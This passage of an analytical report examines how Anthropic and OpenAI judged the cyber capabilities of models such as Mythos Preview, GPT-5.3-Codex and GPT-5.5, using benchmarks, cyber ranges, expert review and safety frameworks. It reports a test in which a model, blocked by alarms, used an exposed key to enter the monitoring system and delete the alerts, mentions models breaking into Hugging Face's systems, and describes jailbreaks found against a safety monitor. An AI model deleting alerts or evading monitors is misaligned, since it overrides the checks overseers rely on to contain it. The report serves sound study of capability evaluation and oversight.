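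The team reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. It wrote one exploit that gave an unauthenticated attacker full control of a FreeBSD file server. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for remote exploits in the evening and had complete, working ones the next morning. This is relevant to Anthropic's concern about unskilled attackers, but the evidence comes from a software company's engineers, not from a controlled trial with novices.

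The team also measured the improvement. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. On roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Opus 4.6 produced one crash at the third of five severity levels and none higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

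The 181 Firefox exploits are far from 181 independent demonstrations. Anthropic ran 250 attempts, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When it removed them, the rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Section 3*. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox, which would normally contain an attack of this kind. Even so, the model repeatedly picked out the two most exploitable flaws from different starting points, and Anthropic reasonably counted this as a skill.

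Expert judgement appears to have decided the verdict. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) named the model's ability to build exploits as one of the primary reasons for the restricted release. In internal testing, they had been most concerned that it could combine partial exploits into complete attacks. They described the April search for zero-days as a qualitative evaluation, and explained that no public benchmark at the time had been hard enough to measure this ability. If their colleagues had found over those weeks that the model's exploits did not work, the results on Cybench and CyberGym would hardly have persuaded Anthropic to withhold it.

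On that comparison, the hands-on work was the deciding evidence. But much of what the researchers reported was fact rather than opinion, since whether a program crashes is a matter of fact, and Anthropic had scored the Firefox and open-source tests by fixed rules. If those results are counted among the scores, the researchers' opinion agreed with the scores. The last step relied most on judgement, going from the finding that the model could write exploits to the conclusion that the public should not have it.

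The decisions on Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come close to a natural experiment, because Anthropic's older tests were at or near their ceiling both times. In February its testers reported that Opus 4.6 failed the hardest tasks, and the company released it with extra protections. In April they reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at tasks of this kind, and the company held it back. The comparison is imperfect because Mythos Preview was also stronger by other measures, but it suggests that Anthropic would have held back Opus 4.6 if the testers' report had been more alarming.

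### The later benchmarks

Harder tests appeared within weeks. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd, covers 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. A model gets the vulnerable code and the patch and has to build an exploit. Software, rather than a human or AI judge, checks for 16 abilities, from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker likes. Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so on any flaw with the standard tools, though one did on two flaws with proprietary software around it.

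ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source programs. With two hours per task and some security defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Anthropic ran both models itself. It also ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, then gave the results and transcripts to the ExploitBench team, who verified them.

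These results came after Anthropic's April judgement about exploit development, and they support it. They also help to explain why some outsiders had doubted the size of the advance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, pointed out that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, so a large gap in exploit development could look small or vanish. Once it had results from newer tests, Epoch found that Mythos Preview was "a big jump" in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code. Experts working by hand had detected this difference before the public tests could show it.

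### How experts checked individual findings

The hands-on work produced thousands of claims, each about a specific flaw in a program. One is about a flaw Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

The flaw is in how OpenBSD handles TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. A computer receiving data over TCP can report which stretches have arrived, so that the sender resends only the gaps. When OpenBSD is the sender, it keeps a list of these gaps. Before updating the list, it checked that the end of each reported stretch was in the expected range, but it did not check the start. An attacker could therefore report a start about two billion positions (2^31) away from the real data. At that distance, OpenBSD's comparison of two positions overflowed, and it treated the same number as both below the gap and above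 everything acknowledged so far. It then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed.

A tester can check this claim without relying on anyone's opinion of Mythos Preview, by sending the packets and seeing whether the machine goes down. For flaws in memory handling, which make up most of those that Carlini and colleagues discuss, a standard tool can confirm automatically that a crash is real. Rating severity takes more judgement, because somebody has to consider what an attacker could do with the flaw and how many systems it affects. For example, the model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but the researchers did not consider it critical because they thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

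Anthropic hired professional security contractors to validate reports before it sent them to the maintainers. By April the contractors had reviewed 198 reports. They rated the flaw's severity exactly as the model had in 89% of them, and within one level of the model's rating in 98%. Carlini and colleagues inferred that, if this pattern held for the remaining findings, the model had discovered over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

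With 198 reports, the 89% has a sampling error of about four or five percentage points. Selection bias is a bigger problem. Anthropic sent the most severe findings for review first, so the 198 are not a random sample of the thousands of findings, and the contractors might agree less often on the rest.

Selecting for severity also makes agreement easier. Suppose that the model rates 80% of the reports critical and 20% high, and that the contractors do the same but assign their ratings at random. They would still agree on

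0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

or 68% of the reports. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two raters achieve. In this invented example it would be

(0.89 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.66

which is good but less striking than 89%. Carlini and colleagues do not give the distribution of ratings alongside their figure, so readers cannot make the correction for the real reports. Nor do they say there whether the contractors saw the model's rating before settling on their own. If they did, some may simply have accepted it.

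Outsiders could check very few of the findings in April, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic would not describe the others. For some of those, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, so that it could later prove it already had the document in April. A hash cannot show that the document's contents are correct.

### The UK's independent test

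The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on its own challenges and networks. The main result in its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, comes from "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial scouting to complete takeover. The Institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

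Mythos Preview also succeeded on 73% of attempts at the Institute's expert-level CTF challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It failed to complete another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. The Institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from this failure, because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office network and so showed little of what it could do with industrial equipment.

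The ranges had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended company systems where the attacker already has access to the network. Within those limits Mythos Preview could carry out an attack by itself. Three successes in ten attempts is also a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be below 10% or above 60%. On the other hand, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. (For comparison, Anthropic put CAISI's analyses of Opus 4.6 at tens of millions of tokens.)

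The Institute independently confirmed Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at long attacks, but it did not check the zero-days or the severity ratings. Anthropic reported similar results from unnamed outside partners who had tested an early version of the model. The partners also reported that the model found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

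The apparent size of the advance depends heavily on the test. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the corrected Cybench score did not change, the average number of steps on the UK range rose by about 38%, and successes on ExploitGym rose roughly tenfold. All three figures can be accurate, but they aren't enough to tell how much more dangerous the newer model is, because that also requires deciding which ability matters most to attackers.

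### Impressions and checkable rulings

Expert judgement can be an overall impression, such as the report that Opus 4.6 was "noticeably more capable" than its predecessor, or a ruling on a single item, such as a contractor's decision that a flaw is critical. These two kinds of judgement fail in different ways.

A second expert can rate the same vulnerability report without seeing the first rating, then compare the two. With enough reports, reviewers can count the disagreements and look for patterns, which is how Anthropic was able to publish a figure. They can't do this with an overall impression unless the people who formed it also recorded what they tried and what happened.

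In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. These cases show that capable people can overrate a model they have just begun to use. They are not evidence that Anthropic's security testers exaggerated, because the claims were about AI research and Anthropic noted that it had followed up mainly positive ones.

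Individual rulings have the opposite weakness because they answer narrow questions. The 198 reviews concern the severity of flaws, not how much help an attacker would need to find and use them. A comment by Seunghyun Lee, a co-author of ExploitBench, comes closer to assessing the model's skill. Mythos Preview had built a highly reliable exploit for a known flaw in V8 for which people had published only unreliable ones. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee said that he had privately discussed the same plan with an earlier exploit's author, and that they had dismissed it as too complex. This is still an opinion about difficulty, but it is a named expert's opinion about a specific exploit, which other specialists can examine and then disagree with him.

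The decision to restrict a model requires a forecast as well as findings confirmed by experts. Carlini and colleagues expect that powerful models will eventually help defenders more than attackers, as happened with fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software random input. In the short term, they argue, attackers could gain the advantage if developers release such models carelessly, so the maintainers of critical software should have them first. The low share of patched flaws supports this, because a public release in April would have let attackers search for flaws that defenders hadn't had time to fix. But the contractors did not assess how quickly attackers would adopt the model or how much a head start would help. Anthropic had to make those judgements, and the 89% agreement rate is not evidence that they were right.

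Anthropic acknowledged in the card that its conclusions about capabilities increasingly relied on "subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". It also called reports from internal users inherently subjective and not necessarily reliable. Both remarks were about the risks that its policy covers, which do not include hacking, but the cyber verdicts depended on the same kind of evidence.

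### Verdicts by comparison

A developer can judge a new model by comparing it with one it has already judged. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Both matched or exceeded Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's internal tests. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the system card, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox test.

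If a new model is weaker than one the developer has already released safely, the older model's protections should be enough, provided that the two have similar strengths and the threat has not changed. Ranking the models is less useful when the new one is stronger, because it shows only that the new model needs at least the same protections. Mythos 5.1 matches or beats Mythos 5, for example, but that does not show how much stronger it is or whether it needs new protections. A series of small improvements, each acceptable compared with the previous model, can also add up to a large one that nobody has assessed as a whole.

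Newer tests can again distinguish the models, so ranking them depends less on fresh expert impressions. ExploitBench can show that one model writes more exploits than another, but not how many exploits make a model too dangerous to release. Anthropic answered that question for Mythos Preview without a threshold, relying largely on its own researchers' work. Later comparisons with a Mythos model are only as sound as Anthropic's judgement of the model it uses as the yardstick.

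## OpenAI's Codex models: high scores that were necessary but not sufficient

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold. Between November 2025 and February 2026, it applied that threshold to three of its Codex models, which it trains for programming. It rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex below High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI began all three verdicts with the same three scored tests and the same rule. A model had to excel at every test to count as High, but doing so did not guarantee that rating. Experts could therefore overrule a high score, but OpenAI's system cards do not show them doing so for any of these models. Expert judgement mattered more to the related question of whether GPT-5.3-Codex could act alone for long periods, because OpenAI had no adequate test for that.

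### The three tests

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits that worked in practice, running an attack from start to finish, and doing both consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI paired these skills with three tests.

CTF challenges test the first skill. OpenAI uses public challenges, and its in-house cybersecurity expert decides which require professional-level knowledge. A solution must chain at least two steps and cannot come straight from a textbook. The model gets 16 attempts at each challenge, from which OpenAI calculates pass@12.

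To test consistency, OpenAI uses CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real flaws in web applications. It ran 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems with the rest. OpenAI gave the model a goal but not the flaw's location or the source code, so the model had to probe each application from outside. OpenAI's experts consider these flaws fairly straightforward, so OpenAI reports pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt.

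The third test is a cyber range. OpenAI runs each scenario 16 times and counts it as passed if the model succeeds at least once. A model with a 10% chance of success per run would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16). The range therefore measures a model's best performance and provides only weak evidence of its consistency.

OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in each test, and they are good reasons not to treat high scores as sufficient. CTF challenges follow pre-scripted attack paths and test isolated skills rather than the ability to run a campaign. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whose flaws OpenAI considers less broadly useful to attackers than flaws in an operating system. The cyber range lacks the defences and monitoring that could interrupt an attack on a hardened target. It is also tidier than a real working network, so the best attack route is easier to find.

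OpenAI does not show why high scores on all three tests should be necessary. A model meets its definition of High if it can automate either whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, yet OpenAI requires it to excel at tests of all three skills. A model that found operating-system flaws at scale but made frequent mistakes on web applications could meet the definition and still fall short of the required score on CVE-Bench. OpenAI bases the requirement on its study of past incidents, but people carried out those attacks, and a model might cause harm in a way that requires fewer of the skills. Taken literally, the rule also stops experts from raising a verdict after a missed score, however alarmed they are.

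The cards do not give the passing score for any of the tests, so readers can see how a model performed and whether OpenAI thought that was enough, but not how close it came to the threshold.

| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card published | 18 November 2025 | 18 December 2025 | 5 February 2026 |
| Professional CTF | 76% | Higher than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
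| CVE-Bench | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| Range scenarios passed at release | 6 of 8, and one in part | 8 of 11 | 12 of 15 |
| Range scenarios passed, February 2026 set | 9 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Verdict | Below High | Below High | Treated as High |

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: below the mark on two tests

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new models, reported in *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* that the model's CTF score had risen from 50% to 76% and its CVE-Bench score from 53% to 80%. OpenAI said both scores were still below its thresholds for potentially High capability. The model therefore could not be rated High under OpenAI's own rule, and experts had no above-threshold score to overrule.

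On the range, the model failed one scenario outright. It had to control a machine through an unreliable connection and then gain higher privileges on it. In another scenario, Leaked Token, it reached the goal through a misconfiguration that the designers had not intended, and OpenAI recorded a partial pass. (OpenAI's later cards count this as a failure.)

Irregular also tested the model, which solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and that the results did not suggest it could automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets or find operationally relevant flaws. Those last two capabilities match the two halves of OpenAI's definition of High almost word for word.

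Irregular's results were odd, however, because GPT-5, released in August, had done slightly better on the same challenges, solving 11 medium and 1 hard, even though GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was far ahead on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI attributed much of the improvement to compaction, which lets the model continue a task after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Irregular had access to compaction but not enough time to experiment with it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked why the company could not have waited a few more days. Irregular may therefore have underestimated the model, so its report is weak evidence that the model lacked the dangerous capability.

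OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed all the evidence and found that the model did not meet the criteria for High. It also recommended harder tests, faster work on safeguards, and continued efforts to bring out the model's full ability when outsiders test it. Its members evidently doubted the tests would stay useful for much longer. But their verdict agreed with both the scores and Irregular's opinion, and nothing in the card suggests that either decided it.

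### GPT-5.2-Codex: not consistent enough

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model" could reach High. Eight days later it released GPT-5.2-Codex and rated it below High, so OpenAI was not yet giving models the higher rating when it was unsure.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) says the model was still below the threshold because it lacked consistency. The model had OpenAI's best CTF result so far and improved on CVE-Bench with a score of 87%, but OpenAI argued that a consistent pattern of mistakes, "even occasional ones", is incompatible with cyber operations at scale.

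The GTG-1002 campaign is a partial counterexample, because its operators tried many targets and tolerated the model's errors. Reliability matters more to an attacker who must stay hidden inside one well-guarded network.

GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of the 11 range scenarios, one fewer than its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It failed two that the older model had solved. OpenAI gave it full credit for solving Leaked Token by an unintended route, but had given GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only a partial pass on that scenario, also for an unintended route. Scoring the range therefore also took some judgement.

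Irregular ran only its medium and hard challenges this time. The model succeeded on 79% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 80% of those at finding and exploiting flaws, and 49% of those at evading detection. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of multi-stage attack scenarios. The addendum contains these figures but no conclusion from Irregular about what they meant for risk.

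The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership made the decision after reviewing "these results and other relevant information". OpenAI does not say what the other information was, whether red teamers contributed to it, or whether the model passed the CTF and range thresholds. Missing the CVE-Bench threshold was enough to keep the model below High under the rule, so the reviewers' judgement again agreed with the scores, as far as the published record shows. Judgement could have mattered more in setting that threshold, but OpenAI does not explain how it chose the number.

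### GPT-5.3-Codex: High without "definitive evidence"

Seven weeks later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out because this was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three tests.

On two of the tests, GPT-5.3-Codex improved little or not at all on December's GPT-5.2-Codex, matching it on the CTF challenges and scoring 90% to its 87% on CVE-Bench. If OpenAI kept the same threshold, the passing score for CVE-Bench must lie between those two scores. Each model had three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts and could easily be chance.

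The improvement is clearer on the range, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. OpenAI's staff learned more from reading the attack logs than from the pass rate. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and exploit it. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without help. It was also the first to complete the scenario with the unreliable connection.

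In a scenario about evading detection, the model set off too many alarms and the system blocked it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and captured the flag. OpenAI had left the key exposed by mistake. After fixing this, OpenAI recorded the scenario as failed, although it called such behaviour "realistic but unintended tradecraft". Real networks also contain such mistakes, so scoring the scenario strictly as a failure may understate what the model could do against a real network.

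Other evidence favoured a lower rating. One of the model's three failures was this detection scenario, which comes closest to the "reasonably hardened targets" in the definition of High. Irregular again reported that the model solved nothing in CyScenarioBench. On Irregular's other challenges, it succeeded in 86% of network attacks and 72% of attempts to find and exploit flaws. GPT-5.2-Thinking, an earlier model that OpenAI had not rated High, scored 100% and 80%. The comparison is rough because Irregular ran the older model with different software around it, but it hardly suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold.

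In November, OpenAI rated its model below High partly because Irregular reported that it had solved none of the hard challenges. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex failed in a similar way but was still rated High. The difference was that it had passed OpenAI's own three tests, so OpenAI asked whether it could rule High out rather than whether it had shown that the model was High.

A precautionary rule of this kind makes sense when the two possible errors have very different costs. Let p be the probability that the model is really High, M the cost of missing it, and S the cost of applying safeguards that it doesn't need. Treating the model as High has the lower expected cost when

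p × M > (1 − p) × S

If missing a High model would do 19 times as much harm as applying needless safeguards, OpenAI should apply safeguards whenever the probability that a model is High exceeds 5%. These figures are invented, and OpenAI published no such calculation. Needless safeguards do some harm, though. One of the safeguards was an automated monitor that looked for dangerous requests and answers. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only about 24% of the answers it flagged were harmful or high-risk, so the monitor could also obstruct legitimate security work.

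Expert opinion about the model's ability does not appear to have decided this verdict either. OpenAI gives the test results as its reason and reports no red teamer's view on whether the model was High. CAISI's experts used the model to find new flaws in real software and saw it continue to make progress after tens of hours of analysis, but OpenAI reports no conclusion from them about the threshold. A confident expert finding that the model was not High might have kept the rating down, but the card reports no such finding, and the test results that suggested the model was not High did not change the rating.

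The expert red teamers described in the card tested the safeguards, mainly the monitor. They spent 3,526 hours on this, using earlier models. In one campaign they found six universal jailbreaks, prompts that got harmful answers in all six test cases. In another they submitted 279 reports of dangerous material that the monitor had missed. OpenAI accepted 132, counting a report only if two expert labellers agreed with it. The UK's AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours of manual work. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the six jailbreaks because it had other layers of protection and could fix the gaps.

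### Should excelling at every test be enough?

Mowshowitz had objected to the rule when OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. He expected a company to treat a model as at least High if it excels at every test. If the company disagrees, he argued, it needs a harder test. He saw only two ways to respond to scores of 76%, 80% and 78%: either they should trigger the next level of concern, or the tests were too easy. (The 78% seems to be seven of the nine range scenarios that OpenAI listed, one of which it had removed from the test.)

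Mowshowitz's argument is about who carries the burden of proof. If high scores never suffice, a developer can respond to every new record by saying that real attacks are harder, which will always be true of a simulation. Under his rule, the developer would have to build a test that the model fails before choosing the lower rating.

OpenAI's case for its rule rests on the weaknesses of the tests. If a model can pass them without being able to attack a defended network, automatically rating it High would impose safeguards only because the tests were easy. The rating would also mean less, since a model that barely passed would get the same label as one that could break into a bank. Harder tests take time to build, and OpenAI would have to overrate models until they were ready.

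Mowshowitz's objection fits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max less well than it first appears to, because the model missed two of OpenAI's thresholds and so had not excelled by OpenAI's standard. But readers could not judge that standard without the passing scores, and 80% on a test of real flaws looks like excelling to anyone who does not know that the passing score is higher. The Safety Advisory Group partly agreed with Mowshowitz, since it had asked for harder tests.

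By February OpenAI's practice was close to what he had asked for. GPT-5.3-Codex passed every test, and OpenAI gave it the safeguards of a High model, while still describing the tests in the same card as "necessary but not sufficient". Passing them was enough for OpenAI to treat the model as High, even though it did not establish that the model was High.

### The dispute over long-range autonomy

The High rating soon led to an argument about which safeguards it required. OpenAI's framework lists several for a model rated High in cybersecurity, including protection against misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The framework requires this protection for "large-scale internal deployment" because a model that is good at hacking might break out of the systems meant to contain it.

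The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. The claim had legal weight because a California law, SB 53, had since January required large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks or face penalties that could run into millions of dollars. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

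OpenAI had written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the framework was meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI did not yet have evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

The framework's text partly supports both sides. The list of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy, which supports the critics. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the same row of the table, but in the column that describes the risk. A separate table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy, which supports OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and said on X that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI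 should in any case have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

Even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have relied on the model's lack of autonomy, because the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a developer can make in a safeguards report. But OpenAI would have had to submit a report to the Safety Advisory Group with evidence for the claim. On OpenAI's reading, the same claim meant that no report was necessary. OpenAI admitted in the card that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a safeguards report, because it checked the model's actions only after the fact.

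The evidence about autonomy was thin. OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for it and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy "based on proxy evaluations and confirmed by internal expert judgments", including those of the Safety Advisory Group. Mowshowitz had foreseen part of this problem when OpenAI adopted the framework, objecting in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had demoted long-range autonomy from a category it tracks closely to one it only researches.

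Expert judgement therefore had more influence here than on the High rating. If the internal experts had concluded that the model could act alone for long periods, OpenAI could hardly have used the proxy scores to conclude otherwise, and by its own reading the safeguards would have applied. But apart from the advisory group, OpenAI does not say who the experts were, and it does not say what they examined or how they defined a long period. The word "confirmed" also implies that the proxy scores already supported the same conclusion, so the experts may only have agreed with them.

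OpenAI also handled doubt differently in the two judgements. It rated the model High because it could not rule out the capability, but it did not apply the misalignment safeguards because it lacked evidence of autonomy. The two abilities overlap considerably, because the framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough for, say, a serious cyberattack. OpenAI had just written that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate cyber operations end to end, so it is hard to see how it could have ruled out long-range autonomy.

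OpenAI could answer that the definition of autonomy includes deceiving people where an attack requires it, which the range did not test. It could also say that misalignment safeguards matter only if the model is inclined to misbehave, and that its monitoring suggested a low inclination. Both are reasonable arguments that the danger is unlikely, but they do not rule it out, which is the standard OpenAI had applied to hacking in the same card.

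California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute revived in July 2026, after OpenAI models in a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, so it does not show that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex. That month, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that a model trained for long-running tasks had failed during internal use in new ways that its pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests.

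## GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra: expert assessment at OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI was already treating its leading models as High in cybersecurity when it assessed whether GPT-5.5 and Astra had reached Critical. It decided that GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, had not, and announced on 1 September that Astra had. Both verdicts depended largely on long attempts to break real, well-defended software, in which Astra produced a complete working exploit but GPT-5.5 never did.

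### Why OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 below Critical

The tests that OpenAI had used for the High threshold could no longer set an upper limit on GPT-5.5's cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it saturated the professional CTF challenges and did slightly better than its predecessors on CVE-Bench. It passed 14 of 15 cyber range scenarios, including the one about evading detection that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed.

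OpenAI used a more open-ended test, VulnLMP, to rule out Critical. The model received the source code of widely used, hardened programs, including browsers, and had to find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits. It had a large amount of computing power and could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel. A crash counted only as a lead. To establish anything stronger, the model had to supply a reproducible result, and a verifier outside its control had to confirm the effect.

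GPT-5.5 kept research campaigns going for days, reproduced crashes and explained their causes. In its best runs, it gained limited control over a target program's behavior. But it did not produce a full exploit by itself, and the verifier confirmed no other result at the Critical level. OpenAI concluded that the main bottleneck was "exploit development judgment". The model could search widely enough, but it was poor at deciding which leads deserved a lot of effort, turning crashes into something an attacker could use, and discarding flaws that could only stop a program.

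This diagnosis relies more on expert opinion than the rest of the evidence does, because a verifier can show that no exploit appeared but not why. An experienced attacker could supply the missing judgement and might get much further with GPT-5.5 than the model got alone. That possibility counts towards High, which concerns bottlenecks for attackers, but not towards Critical's zero-day condition, which excludes human intervention.

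OpenAI describes the campaigns as "supervised and redirected over time", but does not say whether people or software did the redirecting, or what guidance the model received. If skilled people steered the model and it still failed, it would presumably have failed alone too, which would make the result more convincing. Poor guidance would make the result less convincing, because a supervisor who steered the model away from a promising lead would have made failure more likely.

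OpenAI also leaves out how many programs it tested and how many campaigns it ran. If n independent campaigns all fail, then at 95% confidence the true success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 26% for ten campaigns and 3% for a hundred. An attacker who can afford to retry would be content with either.

The other way a model can reach Critical is by devising and carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets. OpenAI ruled this out for GPT-5.5 because the model had done poorly at finding and exploiting new flaws. But a novel attack could also combine known weaknesses in an unexpected way, and none of OpenAI's four in-house cyber tests measured that ability directly.

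### What outside testers found

Irregular also tested GPT-5.5, which solved 7 of the 11 scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench suite at least once, with an average success rate of 26%. GPT-5.4 had solved 5, with an average of 9%, and GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of the suite's scenarios in February. GPT-5.5 also solved all of Irregular's single-skill challenges, with average success rates of 98% for network attacks, 92% for finding and exploiting flaws, and 54% for evading detection.

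Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the improvement as most relevant to novices and moderately skilled operators. For highly skilled experts, Irregular found "targeted assistance" on narrow, well-defined subtasks. It had previously expected models to give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, so its opinion had changed substantially. It still saw obstacles to using the model in real attacks, particularly in operational security (staying hidden and leaving few traces). It asked readers to treat its results as measuring "assisted reasoning" rather than success in real attacks.

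Irregular suggested that the model might remove some bottlenecks by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws, which almost exactly matches OpenAI's definition of High. It called High a "conservative deployment posture" but gave no explicit opinion on whether the model was Critical, so its assessment supports a High rating but provides little evidence for choosing between High and Critical. Irregular also did not report a trial comparing people working with and without the model, so it inferred who would benefit from what the model did by itself.

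According to OpenAI, experts at CAISI, the US government's testing body, had GPT-5.5 look for flaws, exploit them and select targets, and saw only a "marginal increase" in capability over GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.5 outperformed earlier GPT models on CAISI's CTF challenges and its benchmark for finding flaws. OpenAI does not give the scores, so readers cannot tell whether they show a larger advance than the experts saw.

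The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced the most detailed outside figures, but they vary between publications. OpenAI's April card reports a 66.7% success rate for single attempts at the Expert tasks, AISI's hardest CTF challenges, and one completion of the 32-step network attack in ten runs. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's own first published figures, 71.4% and two completions in ten runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three completions in ten runs.

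None of the three publications explains the changes. AISI wrote in May that it had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, but mentioned no new version of GPT-5.5. AISI may have repeated the runs, tested a different version or revised its scoring. The differences are also small enough to be due to chance. A model with a true success rate of 20% would complete one, two or three runs out of ten about 77% of the time. The margin of error on the 66.7% was almost 16 percentage points, so the difference between that score and 71.4% is well within it.

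AISI's tests could not settle whether GPT-5.5 reached the Critical threshold, because the test networks still had no active defenders. AISI drew much the same limited conclusion about GPT-5.5 as it had about Mythos Preview. Its CTF challenges were also becoming too easy. Six of them would take a human expert more than eight hours, and GPT-5.5 solved five of those on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. AISI found that it solved the sixth on every attempt without the limit.

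GPT-5.5 slightly outscored Mythos Preview on AISI's Expert tasks, 71.4% to 68.6%, but those scores don't support The Decoder's suggestion that Anthropic could have skipped its restricted release. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview mainly because the model wrote working exploits for hardened software, an ability that AISI's tasks and networks did not test. OpenAI had tried GPT-5.5 on hardened software and reported no complete exploit. The two companies used different targets and methods, but their hands-on results help explain why they treated the models differently more than AISI's scores do.

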